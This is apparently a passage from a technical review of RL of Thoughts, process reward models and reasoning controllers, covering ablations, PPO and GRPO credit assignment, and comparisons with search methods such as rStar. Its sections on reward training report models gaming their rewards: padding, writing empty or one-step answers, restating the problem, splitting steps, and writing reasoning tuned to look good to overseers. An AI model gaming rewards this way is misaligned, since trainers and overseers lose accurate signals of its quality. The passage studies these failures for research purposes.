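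Two of the substitutes are language models that read the whole solution instead of the seven marks. In theory, this should reduce state aliasing, because the text contains everything the marks leave out. But the prompted model got only 39% of the trained controller's gain over direct answers, and the fine-tuned model got almost none. Hao and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned language model has far more parameters to adjust and must learn to extract what the small controller gets directly from the seven questions. The poor result may therefore reflect too little training, and doesn't show that seven marks are better than the full text.

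### A stronger baseline than direct answers

Direct answering is an easy baseline to beat. Self-consistency with four chain-of-thought samples from the same reasoner scored 92.12 on GSM8K, 38.84 on GPQA and 78.45 on StrategyQA, an average of 69.80. This closes 71% of the gap between direct answering and the trained controller, and beats all the substitute rules. The trained controller's average is still 2.4 points higher, but about four-fifths of that lead comes from GPQA.

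Self-consistency combines a vote with worked examples in the prompt, and the examples may matter more than the vote. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 67.62 on the same three sets with direct answers, 72.97 with single traces and worked examples, and 73.23 with the four-sample vote.

The trained controller's score also reflects a vote over three runs, which no ablation removes. Hao and colleagues don't say whether the substitute rules used a vote too. If the rules ran only once, part of the gap between them and the trained controller comes from the vote rather than from better choices. A single-run score for the trained controller would show how much the vote contributes.

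### Replacing the reward

The next ablation keeps the controller and changes the model that rewards it during training.

| Reward model | GSM8K | GPQA | StrategyQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (a stronger PRM) | 93.10 | 45.31 | 80.06 | 72.82 |
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 92.87 | 44.64 | 79.04 | 72.18 |
| Math-Shepherd's PRM with added noise | 92.49 | 42.41 | 77.15 | 70.68 |
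| ORM | 91.96 | 41.52 | 73.94 | 69.14 |

The ORM version beats direct answers by 5.25 points and the standard version beats them by 8.29, so the ORM version achieves 63% of the standard version's gain. The share is 77% on GPQA and half on StrategyQA. Hao and colleagues nevertheless call the step scores crucial. Their claim is reasonable if self-consistency is the baseline, because the ORM controller scores 0.7 points below self-consistency and only the controllers trained with PRMs score above it.

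It is less clear that the timing of the reward causes the 3-point difference between the ORM and the PRM. Hao and colleagues describe the ORM as a "minimal quality PRM", which could mean that it scored every partial solution, but badly. The experiment would then compare a good scorer with a poor one. If the ORM scored only final answers, its reward favoured stopping early, because γ = 0.9 discounts later rewards, while the PRM's sum of step scores favoured continuing. In another test, accuracy rose as the system used longer sequences of operations, so the PRM controller may do better partly because it reasons for longer. Comparing the two controllers at the same number of operations would settle this.

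Luck in training could also explain the difference. Each change to the reward requires training a new controller, and in the transfer tests controllers differed by up to 3.3 points with the same reasoner. A 3-point difference between two controllers is therefore weaker evidence than the small spread over five runs suggests.

Replacing Math-Shepherd's PRM with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores more than twice as high on ProcessBench, raised the average by only 0.64 points. That is about 13 more right answers out of 2,454, which could easily be chance. One possible explanation is that ProcessBench measures how well a PRM finds the first mistake, and this ability isn't what makes a reward useful for a controller. Another is that a controller with seven marks and five operations is too simple to benefit much from a more accurate reward.

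In the noisy version, Hao and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each score, and performance fell by 1.5 points. Random errors like these do the least harm because they are too high as often as they are too low, so they cancel out over many episodes. A PRM that consistently overrates polished text would do more damage, since further training would only make the controller more likely to make the wrong choice. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the system would work with the mistakes PRMs actually make.

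### What a weakly predictive score can teach

Averaged over the first four steps, the correlation between Math-Shepherd's scores and a correct final answer was 0.22 on MATH, 0.21 on GPQA and 0.19 on StrategyQA. These correlations are too weak to justify accepting or rejecting a single solution. For example, suppose that half of all solutions succeed and that the PRM gives only two scores, high and low, equally often. With a correlation of 0.21, 60.5% of high-scoring solutions would succeed, compared with 39.5% of low-scoring ones.

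A controller has an easier task, because it compares averages. Suppose that scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 and that Refine, in some kind of state, leads to scores 0.05 higher than Debate does. One trial of each says almost nothing. After 400 trials of each, the standard error of the difference is

0.25 × √(2/400) = 0.018,

and the gap of 0.05 is nearly three times as large. The whole training run has up to 15,000 choices, so differences of this size are within reach if the controller can pool similar states.

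The averages are useful only if the operation with the higher score also leads to more right answers. The published correlations can't establish this because they mix easy and hard problems. If the PRM gives high scores to easy problems and low scores to hard ones, its scores will correlate with success even if they don't distinguish good operations from bad ones on the same problem. The correlation within a single problem could also be higher than 0.2. A direct test would start from one partial solution, apply each of two operations many times, and check whether the one with the higher average score also produces more right answers.

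Hao and colleagues read the correlations more favourably. They conclude that the PRM also gives reliable feedback on GPQA and StrategyQA, the two sets outside mathematics, because all the correlations are positive, including those on these two sets. They use this to explain why the controller transfers to them. The explanation doesn't fit their main results, because that controller trained only on MATH problems, and the PRM never scored a GPQA or StrategyQA solution while the controller trained. How well the PRM judges those solutions matters only for the separate controllers trained on those two sets.

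### Corrupting the seven marks

The controller also depends on the reasoner's assessment of its own work, which Hao and colleagues judged accurate in 82 of 100 cases. They also tested the reasoner on planted errors. In one GSM8K problem, Mark has ten yellow flowers and 80% more purple ones. The reasoner correctly accepted 10 × (1 + 0.8) = 18, rejected the set-up of 10 × 0.8 = 8, and rejected the arithmetic of 10 × (1 + 0.8) = 17. However, this is a single easy problem, and the reasoner hadn't made the errors itself.

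A larger test corrupted the marks before the trained controller received them.

| Marks | GSM8K | GPQA | StrategyQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.87 | 44.64 | 79.04 | 72.18 |
| Noise at 30% | 92.27 | 43.75 | 71.32 | 69.11 |
| Noise at 50% | 91.74 | 34.82 | 68.41 | 64.99 |
| Entirely random | 89.76 | 28.13 | 65.50 | 61.13 |

The system did worse than direct answering when its marks were replaced with random ones. If the controller had learned one routine and ignored its input, this change would not have affected the score, so Hao and colleagues are right to conclude that the controller uses the marks.

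The result for 50% noise is puzzling because it is almost 4 points higher than the result for random marks. Hao and colleagues say that half of the "state bits" are flipped. If each mark is a yes or no with an even chance of being reversed, it carries no information, and the two results should match. Perhaps the marks kept the prompt's 0-to-3 scale and the noise changed only some of them. Or the random marks may have formed combinations that never occur in practice, such as correct arithmetic in a step without any arithmetic, and made the network respond unpredictably.

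At 30% noise, the system lost about 53 right answers on StrategyQA, nearly all of its total loss, and only four on GPQA. Its GPQA result, which is its best, therefore holds up despite considerable error in the marks. This fits the earlier sign that controllers learn general habits more than precise responses to each state.

Noise at 30% is also far heavier than the reasoner's natural error rate. If the noise changes each of the seven marks independently, only 0.7⁷, or 8%, of assessments remain unchanged. But the reasoner's own errors are probably more harmful than the same number of random errors, because a reasoner that has just made a mistake by misunderstanding the problem is likely to misunderstand it again when it assesses the step.

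The failed run on the polynomial problem follows this pattern, because the reasoner marked its own wrong equation as correct. The controller then chose Debate, which only compares plans for the next step, so the equation stayed in place. Better self-assessment would help here. In the cosine problem, the marks were right but the controller chose an unnecessary Refine, which a better policy would help prevent. Hao and colleagues infer from the overall gains that failures like these are a minority, but they don't count how often each kind occurs, so it is hard to know which part most needs improving.

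### Changing the library

The two rules that repeat one operation show roughly how much a single operation can help. Using Refine every time added 0.25 points to the average for direct answers, and using Debate every time added 1.14. Both gains are much smaller than the full system's, so its gain doesn't come from one powerful prompt.

Hao and colleagues also measured how much each operation raised the PRM's score when the controller used it. Debate raised it most in mathematics, Decompose in science and Refine on everyday facts. These figures don't show how much each operation adds to accuracy, because the controller was trained to increase the same PRM's scores and also selects when to use each operation. If it uses Refine only on poor steps, Refine has more room to raise the score than an operation it uses on good ones.

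Adding operations is a cleaner test. The averages below are lower than the earlier ones only because MATH (5,000 problems) replaces GSM8K.

| Library | MATH | GPQA | StrategyQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 76.70 | 44.64 | 79.04 | 66.79 |
| With Rephrasing | 77.30 | 45.54 | 80.20 | 67.68 |
| With Follow-up question | 76.78 | 43.97 | 79.24 | 66.66 |
| With Compression | 76.06 | 43.53 | 77.87 | 65.82 |

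Rephrasing, which reorganises the reasoning so far, raised the number of problems solved by 30 on MATH, four on GPQA and eight on StrategyQA. Each gain is about the size of the standard error for its set or smaller, so the agreement across the three sets is better evidence than any single gain. Follow-up question, which makes the reasoner pose and answer a subquestion, had almost no effect. It overlaps with Decompose, and Hao and colleagues suspect that a model gains little from questioning itself.

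Adding compression, an operation that condenses the reasoning, made every result slightly worse. Hao and colleagues say this is probably because information gets lost, but that doesn't explain why the controller chose to compress. An extra operation can't lower the best possible result, since a controller can always ignore it. If the drop in results is real, the controller failed to learn to ignore compression during training, perhaps because the PRM gives high scores to short, tidy text. In that case, adding an operation to the library can worsen results even when using it is optional.

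All three additions rework or extend the existing line of reasoning. They don't let the system erase a step, run a program or test a small case, so the experiment can't show how much operations like these would help.

### Tests by other researchers

These ablations come from one group's work with a single 7-billion-parameter reasoner, and no other group seems to have replicated them. The closest outside evidence concerns one of the controller's choices, whether to stop or check. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained a gate that takes a finished attempt by a frozen Qwen3-4B model and either accepts the answer or has the same model verify it. They trained the gate on 2,000 MATH training problems for which they had recorded which wrong answers verification corrected and which right answers it spoiled. In the table, "spoiled" is the percentage of all problems on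 which a right answer became wrong, and the MATH columns cover 500 problems.

| Policy | MATH correct | MATH spoiled | MATH tokens | GSM8K correct | GSM8K spoiled | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, limit 4,096 tokens | 59.0 | 0 | 4,313 | 93.4 | 0 | 1,180 |
| Verify every answer | 75.5 | 2.2 | 8,125 | 93.4 | 1.25 | 2,932 |
| Verify when the gate says so | 76.3 | 1.0 | 7,104 | 94.5 | 0 | 1,335 |
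| Accept, limit 8,192 tokens | 76.0 | 0 | 5,124 | 94.5 | 0 | 1,157 |

Compared with verifying every answer, choosing when to verify halved the number of correct answers that verification made wrong on MATH. This supports the idea that a controller helps avoid needless checks, although the gain in accuracy was small and not statistically significant. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, verifying every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%.

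A simple gate formula using signals such as the length of the attempt and whether it had hit the token limit came within 0.4 points of a gate built on a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. Hitting the limit was especially informative. On GSM8K, verification raised accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6% on the 38 attempts that the limit had cut short, but lowered it from 95.7% to 94.6% on the completed ones. This fits the finding that a controller of 2,566 parameters can be enough, but also shows that a good choice may depend on something much simpler than judging the reasoning.

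The last row matters most for RL of Thoughts. Giving the model a higher token limit on its first attempt worked as well as the gate and used fewer tokens overall. The ablations by Hao and colleagues don't include this control, in which the reasoner uses the same number of tokens on ordinary reasoning. Without it, the benefit of choosing operations well is hard to separate from the benefit of generating more text.

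A small experiment by Paul (2026), in *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe for Making Frozen LLM*, shows how strong a well-tuned fixed routine can be. It compared learned controllers, which chose among 729 combinations of settings for a frozen model, such as whether to plan first and how to check the answer, with one fixed combination that used automatically selected worked examples. On tasks that required software tools, with Anthropic's Haiku as the frozen model, the fixed routine succeeded 96% of the time, while two kinds of learned controller reached only 61% to 65%, even after 300 episodes. The learned controllers did better in a few cases, including the same tool tasks with Qwen2.5-7B. Paul attributes most of the failure to having too many options for so few episodes. RL of Thoughts largely avoids this problem because it has five operations and 3,000 episodes, but its ablations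 don't compare the controller with a fixed routine tuned as carefully.

The experiments also leave out the most obvious alternative, which is to spend the same compute on training the reasoner. Hao and colleagues compare their system with fine-tuned models only through published scores, without matching compute. Their 3,000 training episodes produced about 4.3 million output tokens. At 362 tokens for a direct answer to a MATH problem, Qwen2.5-14B could have used those tokens to write about 12,000 answers, or eight attempts at each of 1,500 problems. The actual training run would have to be smaller, because updating the model's parameters also takes compute and hard problems need longer answers. But the trained reasoner would then answer each question in one pass, without the repeated self-assessments or the extra calls that every operation requires.

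## Training experiments that compare step rewards with final-answer rewards

Training the reasoner has worked more reliably with final-answer rewards than with PRM scores alone. Models trained only on PRM scores have learned to pad their answers or write nothing. Step rewards can help when the training also checks the final answer, but in the clearest comparisons from 2026 they add only one to three percentage points. A reasoner in training has much more room to exploit a PRM's errors than a small controller does, because the reasoner can change every word it writes.

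### How a reward changes the reasoner

Most of these experiments use one of two algorithms. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reasoner writes a batch of responses, and the algorithm gives each token an advantage A, which estimates how much better the response went from there than expected. Training then makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely. To keep each update small, PPO maximises

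min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. With ε = 0.2, raising a good token's probability from 0.10 to 0.12 counts in full, but going beyond 0.12 in the same update brings no further gain.

PPO computes advantages using a value model, which predicts the final reward from the text so far. If a step receives reward r and the prediction moves from V(s) to V(s′), the step's basic credit is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, a step that raises the prediction from 0.4 to 0.7 gets a credit of 0.3 even if r is zero. So PPO can credit individual steps without a PRM, as long as its value model is accurate. Gao and colleagues use this in their segment method, which learns values only at the ends of segments. They report higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO using only a final-answer reward.

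The value model is usually about as large as the reasoner, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value model and instead compares several responses to the same question. With outcome rewards, every token in a response gets the same advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four responses is right, each of its tokens gets an advantage of 1.73, and each token in the other three gets −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reasoner learns nothing from the question.

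With step rewards, GRPO normalises each step's score against all the step scores in the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the last step. The table shows this for two invented responses.

| Response | Step scores | Normalised scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 1.17, 1.17, −1.33 | 1.00, −0.17, −1.33 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.50, −0.50 | −1.00, −0.50 |

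Training with step rewards makes the first step of response A more likely and the third less likely, while an outcome reward would make all three more likely or all three less likely. The second step becomes slightly less likely despite its score of 0.9, because a bad step follows it.

Both algorithms usually include a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the reasoner. The penalty slows both over-optimisation and useful learning. DeepSeek set its coefficient to 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and to 0.001 in its later work on R1.

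### Early successes with step rewards

*DeepSeekMath* compared step rewards with final-answer rewards on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Step rewards did better on two benchmarks, but the paper shows this only as curves on a graph. Both rewards came from trained models, so the experiment didn't test step rewards against an exact check of the answer. DeepSeek also retrained the reward model on the reasoner's newer responses, mixed with 10% of the older data. This improved the results further, mostly in the first round.

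Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, put the gain from automatically labelled PRMs in earlier training at only 1–2% over outcome reward models. They argued that the PRMs were measuring the wrong thing. Their own reward for a step is

Q^π(s, a) + α × A^μ(s, a).

The first term is the reasoner's chance of reaching the right answer after the step. The second is the progress reward from the theory, which measures how much the step changes the chance that a separate model μ, called the prover, succeeds. The number α sets the weight of the progress reward.

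The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose the reasoner succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 20% after another. A prover that makes four attempts and keeps the best one succeeds 34% and 59% of the time, so the gap grows from 10 points to 25. With 32 attempts, it succeeds 97% and 99.9% of the time, and the gap shrinks to about 3 points. If the prover is the reasoner itself, the extra term changes nothing, because training already uses the reasoner's own advantages.

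Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Adding the progress reward raised accuracy by more than 7% over the outcome reward alone and made training about six times as sample-efficient. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, even though they soon surpassed it. Models trained with the progress reward also kept more variety in their solutions. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the model trained on outcomes alone solved fewer problems than the fine-tuned model without reinforcement learning.

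Another version rewarded the prover's chance of success, Q^μ, instead of the change in that chance, A^μ. The reasoner learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". If the prover would solve the problem 80% of the time anyway, restating the question gets a reward of 0.8 under Q^μ and about zero under A^μ. This is the double counting that the theory predicted. In one example, the model restated a question about choosing a committee from 25 club members, wrote down the correct formula and then got the wrong number.

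### Why DeepSeek dropped PRMs

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and *Nature* published the work that September. The lab first trained a version called R1-Zero from a base model with 671 billion parameters, without showing it any worked reasoning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). One reward came from a program that checked the final answer in mathematics or ran code against tests, and a second covered the format of the response. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote over 16 samples.

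DeepSeek had also tried PRMs early in the project. It gives these reasons for dropping them:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may not be good enough and people can't label enough steps.
- The reasoner learns to exploit the PRM, and retraining the PRM takes extra computation and complicates the process.

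DeepSeek still found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but judged their benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation. It gives no accuracy figures for these attempts and says they don't prove that PRMs can't work. R1-Zero's success is therefore strong evidence that step rewards aren't necessary, but weaker evidence that they don't help.

The objection about exploitation also applies to learned outcome rewards. DeepSeek ruled out trained reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored steps or whole answers. It used them for general requests in a later stage of R1's training, but only for the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 updates, because longer training could lead the model to exploit them. The important difference may be between an exact check and a learned score, rather than between answers and steps.

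Final-answer rewards have their own weakness, because they work only if the model sometimes reaches the correct answer. DeepSeek's first attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. But in a later experiment, Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Small models can therefore learn from final-answer rewards, at least if they have already been trained heavily on mathematics.

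For general requests, DeepSeek scored helpfulness only on R1's final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning before it. Rewarding visible reasoning may also teach a model to write steps that look good, which could make them less informative to the people overseeing it.

### Padding, empty answers and single steps

A later paper, *PAPO* (2026), shows this exploitation in a Qwen2.5-7B model trained for 1,000 updates on PRM scores alone. The model's accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, fell to 2.4%. On two hard problems, all six of its sampled responses were wrong. Its responses to these problems were two to three times as long as the comparison models', and several drifted into filler. On an easier problem, all three samples were right, but one was much longer than necessary.

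The opposite can also happen. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes training the same Qwen model on the scores of a PRM built from step labels. After about 30 iterations, the model began to write empty or nearly empty responses, which the PRM scored highly. An empty response contains no mistakes, so a PRM that has learned to detect mistakes may not give it a low score. With a PRM built without step labels, the model wrote one step and stopped. In a further run, the trivial answers disappeared, but the model put its whole solution into a single long step, so the step reward became a reward for the whole response.

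*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the problem to adding up step scores. Its method, PURE, uses the lowest score in the response instead. In one example, a response has three opening steps of general thinking, then six steps of a flawed solution. Adding up the scores gave the opening steps advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, so training would encourage the reasoner to think about a question without solving it. PURE gave all nine steps negative advantages, with the largest penalty, −0.32, on the first wrong step.

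PURE gets this effect by changing each step score rᵢ to

rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T).

A small T gives nearly all the weight to the lowest score. With T = 0.1, scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 become about 0.001, 0.199 and 0.002. The usual training code can then add these up. The total from the first or second step onward is about 0.20, the lowest score, while the total for the third step is only about 0.002.

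Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using a PRM built from the human labels in PRM800K. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed almost immediately. When they used the minimum step score instead, the models did about as well as models trained with verifiable rewards from checked answers, in 30% as many updates. The best model, trained with PRM scores and 10% of the verifiable rewards, reached 82.5% on AMC23 and averaged 53.3% over five benchmarks.

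Scoring a response by its lowest step reward also favors responses with very few steps, because an extra step can lower the score but never raise it. Cheng and colleagues saw responses with one step or none, and they changed how they calculate the baseline for step rewards to prevent one of these failures. Rewarding checked answers also failed in some runs. The checker accepted long, repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

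### Learning step rewards from final answers

PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids the need for step labels. It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), where the PRM is a language model φ that learns only from whether each final answer is right. The reward for a token is

β × log(π_φ / π_ref),

where π_φ is the probability that φ gives the token, π_ref is the probability from a reference model, and β is a scaling constant. If φ gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, the reward is β log 2, or about 0.69β. Training adjusts φ so that the sum over a response predicts whether its answer is correct. The rewards within a step add up to that step's reward.

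In the 2024 experiments, the PRM φ learned from 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each, and adding step labels brought no further improvement. PRIME combines φ's step rewards with the final-answer reward and keeps training φ on the reasoner's new responses. The answer checker labels these responses, so φ can adapt to unfamiliar text from the reasoner without new human labels.

This answers much of DeepSeek's complaint about labels and some of its complaint about retraining, though φ still takes computation. It still requires a checker, since implicit PRMs of this kind rely heavily on true answers, as Cheng and colleagues point out. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only for tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome. The paper's own version for AI agents learns from which of two attempts went better, so it can also use partly successful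 outcomes.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A PRM that writes out its reasoning before scoring can judge more accurately and may also be harder to exploit. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with such PRMs, which were not given the correct answers. The best version outperformed training with rewards for matching the correct answer on every benchmark reported. This may be because the PRM also rejects correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, which a final-answer checker accepts.

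The result depended on strict format rules, which required each response to contain exactly one final answer and nothing after it. Without these rules, the reasoner reached a perfect training reward within 50 to 100 updates by exploiting the PRMs. With an outcome reward model, training suddenly collapsed at about update 400.

Another version based 60% of the reward on the judge's overall verdict and 40% on the average step score. The reasoner learned to split simple operations into needless substeps. Suppose one of a solution's four steps is wrong, so 75% are correct. Splitting the three correct steps into nine increases that share to 90% and raises the reward by 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, although the solution is no better.

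### The comparisons from 2026

The cleanest comparison, in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), uses no learned PRM. Its logic problems have known correct reasoning, so a program can compare each response's steps with the reference. The reward weights step matching by λ and the final answer by 1 − λ, and the experiment varies λ from 0 to 1 in two training mixes.

When only the final answer was rewarded (λ = 0), training made the models worse at abductive problems, which ask for an explanation of given facts. A step weight of just 0.2 was enough to prevent this in both mixes. But the experiment scored steps against a complete correct solution, which real problems rarely have, and it doesn't show how well step rewards from a learned PRM would work.

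*GRPO-VPS* (2026) adds step supervision to ordinary GRPO. On four benchmarks, this raised one model's average from 41.0% to 43.6% and another's from 51.2% to 52.3%. Most of the total improvement still came from final-answer rewards, since plain GRPO had already added 25.1 points to the first model and 29.9 to the second. Responses also became 11% to 14% shorter, so step rewards don't necessarily cause padding. However, the first model lost 3.3 points on one benchmark, and S-GRPO, another method with step supervision, did worse on average than plain GRPO for both models.

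Outside mathematics, a program often can't check an answer exactly because the same answer can take many forms. Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *P2S*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, use probabilities from the reasoner itself as step rewards. They first show the reasoner the question and the correct answer and have it write several explanations. They keep the one that makes the correct answer most probable. For each step of a normal response, they then measure how much the work so far raises the probability of some later part of that explanation:

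log π(rest of explanation | question, work so far) − log π(rest of explanation | question, masked work).

The subtraction is needed because some text is probable whatever came before it. P2S weights later steps more heavily than earlier ones, which gives the model room to explore at first. It uses the step reward only when every response in a group fails, and otherwise uses the outcome reward alone. Step rewards therefore give GRPO a training signal it would otherwise lack when all the outcomes are equally bad, and they can't outweigh a correct answer.

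Zhong and colleagues tested P2S on DROP, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and on medical exam questions. The table compares P2S with the same fine-tuning and GRPO but no step rewards. The accuracies are averages over three language-model judges.

| Test and reasoner size | Without step rewards | With step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| DROP, 1.5 billion | 68.40 | 70.70 |
| DROP, 3 billion | 74.41 | 77.30 |
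| Medical questions, 1.5 billion | 22.38 | 24.28 |

The gains are consistent but small. Each test has 2,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of about one point from sampling alone. On the medical questions, P2S beat the next-best method, which scored 22.94, by only 1.3 points.

A poorly designed step reward can be worse than none. In ablations by Zhong and colleagues, accuracy on DROP fell to 67.97 when all steps were weighted equally, slightly below the score without step rewards. It fell to 66.21 when they picked the reference explanation at random instead of choosing the best one.

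Their results also show why relying on a learned outcome reward is risky. One rival method trained the reasoner on scores from a small verifier. On the medical questions, the trained model scored 27.45% when graded by this verifier, but 19.18% when graded by Claude and 17.20% when graded by GPT-4o. Most of the gap existed before training, when the verifier's score was already too high at 27.00%. But during training, the GPT-4o score fell by two points while the verifier's score rose slightly.

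*PAPO* uses step rewards to compare correct responses with each other. A right answer with poor reasoning gets less credit than one with good reasoning, but a wrong answer can't gain from well-written steps. Training this way did better than training on the outcome reward alone, while the model trained on PRM scores alone collapsed.

Results with very small models are less clear. Chen, Zheng and colleagues compared GRPO with their own method, which ranks solutions by average step score and retrains the PRM each round. On GSM8K, GRPO scored higher with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (46.2% to 41.6%), but the step-based method scored higher with Llama-3.2-1B (34.2% to 26.5%) and Gemma-2-2B (49.7% to 44.7%). The two methods also update the reasoner differently, so the reward may not explain these gaps. The experiment supports retraining the PRM regularly, since the PRM and reasoner agreed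 most closely when they came from the same round.

Where a reliable checker exists, the evidence favours using it as the main reward and step rewards as a supplement. Step rewards are most useful when every attempt fails, when right answers often come from wrong reasoning, or when responses are too long. Training on a PRM alone can work, as PURE and *ScalePRM* show, but whether it succeeds or collapses depends on small design choices. Nearly all these comparisons use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A stronger model might gain less from step rewards because it learns to judge its own steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes work in which models developed some of this ability through reinforcement learning without a separate PRM.

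### What carries over to a fixed library

With a fixed library of operations, each step is whatever one operation adds to the solution. This addresses DeepSeek's first complaint, since nobody has to divide free-form text into steps. Because the reasoner is frozen, it also can't learn to write blank lines or pack a whole solution into one step. The controller's closest equivalent to these behaviors is choosing Terminate immediately.

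The complaint about labels still applies, because the library makes it easy to identify where a debate begins and ends, but not to tell whether it improved the solution. PRMs still learn mostly from ordinary solution steps. Final answers could provide the missing labels, as they do in PRIME. For each operation, one could measure how often it leads to success in similar states.

Exploitation of the PRM is less likely in RL of Thoughts, but still possible. RL of Thoughts uses 3,000 episodes to adjust 2,566 parameters, while R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million responses to adjust a very large model. A controller with so few choices can't search for strange text that the PRM would score too highly, but it can still learn to overuse operations that produce high scores. An unnecessary Refine is much like the padding in these experiments, although the limit of five operations restricts how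 much text it can add.

Rephrasing, which Hao and colleagues added to their library in one ablation, is a closer match because it restates the reasoning so far, much as Setlur and colleagues' model learned to restate the question. Math-Shepherd's PRM mostly estimates the chance of success, and RL of Thoughts adds up its scores, so a restatement can earn a high reward without making progress. Rephrasing did no visible harm in the ablation, where accuracy rose slightly. Rewarding the change in score would weaken the controller's incentive to rephrase when it doesn't help.

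Hao and colleagues could also easily add a final-answer check, because their MATH training problems come with correct answers. They chose problems that the reasoner had failed, so many episodes would earn no outcome reward. The rule from P2S suits this situation, since the system could run several episodes on each problem, use the checker's reward if any of them succeeds, and use the PRM's scores only if they all fail. Hao and colleagues' ablations replaced one learned reward with another and didn't test such a combination.

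## Comparisons with other controllers and with search

Several other systems choose reasoning operations from a list, most of them without a process reward model (PRM). Search methods try many sequences of operations on each question, which helps weak models a great deal but takes a lot of computation. Two controllers from 2026 learn from final answers and steer models that already reason at length. They typically cut the text these models generate by 20% to 60%, but their effect on accuracy depends heavily on the model, the token budget and the test settings.

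### Searching through sequences of operations

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2024) introduced rStar in *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers*. It was the strongest of the search methods that Hao and colleagues compared with RL of Thoughts. rStar's library has five operations: write one step, write all the remaining steps, pose and answer a subquestion, answer that subquestion again, and rephrase the question.

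rStar explores sequences of these operations by Monte Carlo tree search. The question is the root of a tree, each branch is an operation, and each node holds the text that the reasoner wrote for it. One round of the search has four stages:

- **Selection.** Starting from the root, the program keeps moving to the child node with the highest value of Q/N + c√(ln N_parent / N). Q is the total reward from earlier rounds through that node, N is the number of those rounds, and c sets how much the search explores.
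- **Expansion.** At the end of the explored part of the tree, the reasoner carries out the available operations, and each result becomes a new node.
- **Simulation.** The reasoner continues with further operations until it reaches an answer or the depth limit.
- **Back-propagation.** The program adds the answer's reward to every node on the path.

Suppose c = 1 and the root has had 16 visits. Nine went to a "one step" node with an average reward of 0.6, and two to a "rephrase" node with an average of 0.4. The formula gives 0.6 + 0.56 = 1.16 for the first and 0.4 + 1.18 = 1.58 for the second, so the search tries rephrasing again despite its lower average. If the next three visits go to the "rephrase" node and its average stays at 0.4, the "one step" node then has the higher score.

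rStar rewards an answer according to its support in a majority vote, so it needs neither a PRM nor the correct answer. Qi and colleagues also tried having the reasoner score its own intermediate steps. This lowered LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 74.4% to 70.3%, and they describe such self-scoring by small models as nearly random. RL of Thoughts relies on similar self-assessment for its seven marks, but it uses stronger reasoners and asks them narrower questions.

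The search takes a lot of compute because it starts afresh on every question. Qi and colleagues run 32 rounds, each up to five operations deep, or eight on MATH. Expanding one node can take about a dozen calls to the reasoner, since the search generates up to five versions of a single step and five of a subquestion. Hao and colleagues reported only about 3,250 tokens per question for rStar, or roughly 100 per round if they ran 32 rounds. They probably ran a smaller search, so their comparison may understate both the tokens rStar uses and its accuracy.

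On GSM8K, rStar raised LLaMA3-8B-Instruct from 74.5% to 91.1% and LLaMA2-7B from 12.5% to 63.9%. Search accounts for only part of these gains. When a majority vote picked the answer from the search results, LLaMA2-7B reached 27.2%. The rest of the gain came from a second model, Phi3-mini, which receives the opening of each solution and finishes it independently. rStar then chooses among the solutions on which the two models agree. Phi3-mini scores 83.5% on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, so it checks LLaMA2-7B's solutions as a stronger model rather than as a peer.

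Random sampling with the same checker performs almost as well as rStar's search. For LLaMA3-8B, 128 ordinary chain-of-thought samples filtered by Phi3-mini gave 85.1% on GSM8K, compared with 85.5% for rStar. On StrategyQA, rStar led by two points.

A larger library of operations helped slightly. LLaMA3-8B solved 70.5% of 200 GSM8K problems with only the subquestion operation, and adding the other four one at a time raised this to 75.0%. The gain was nine problems, too few to show which additions mattered.

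### Doing the search in advance

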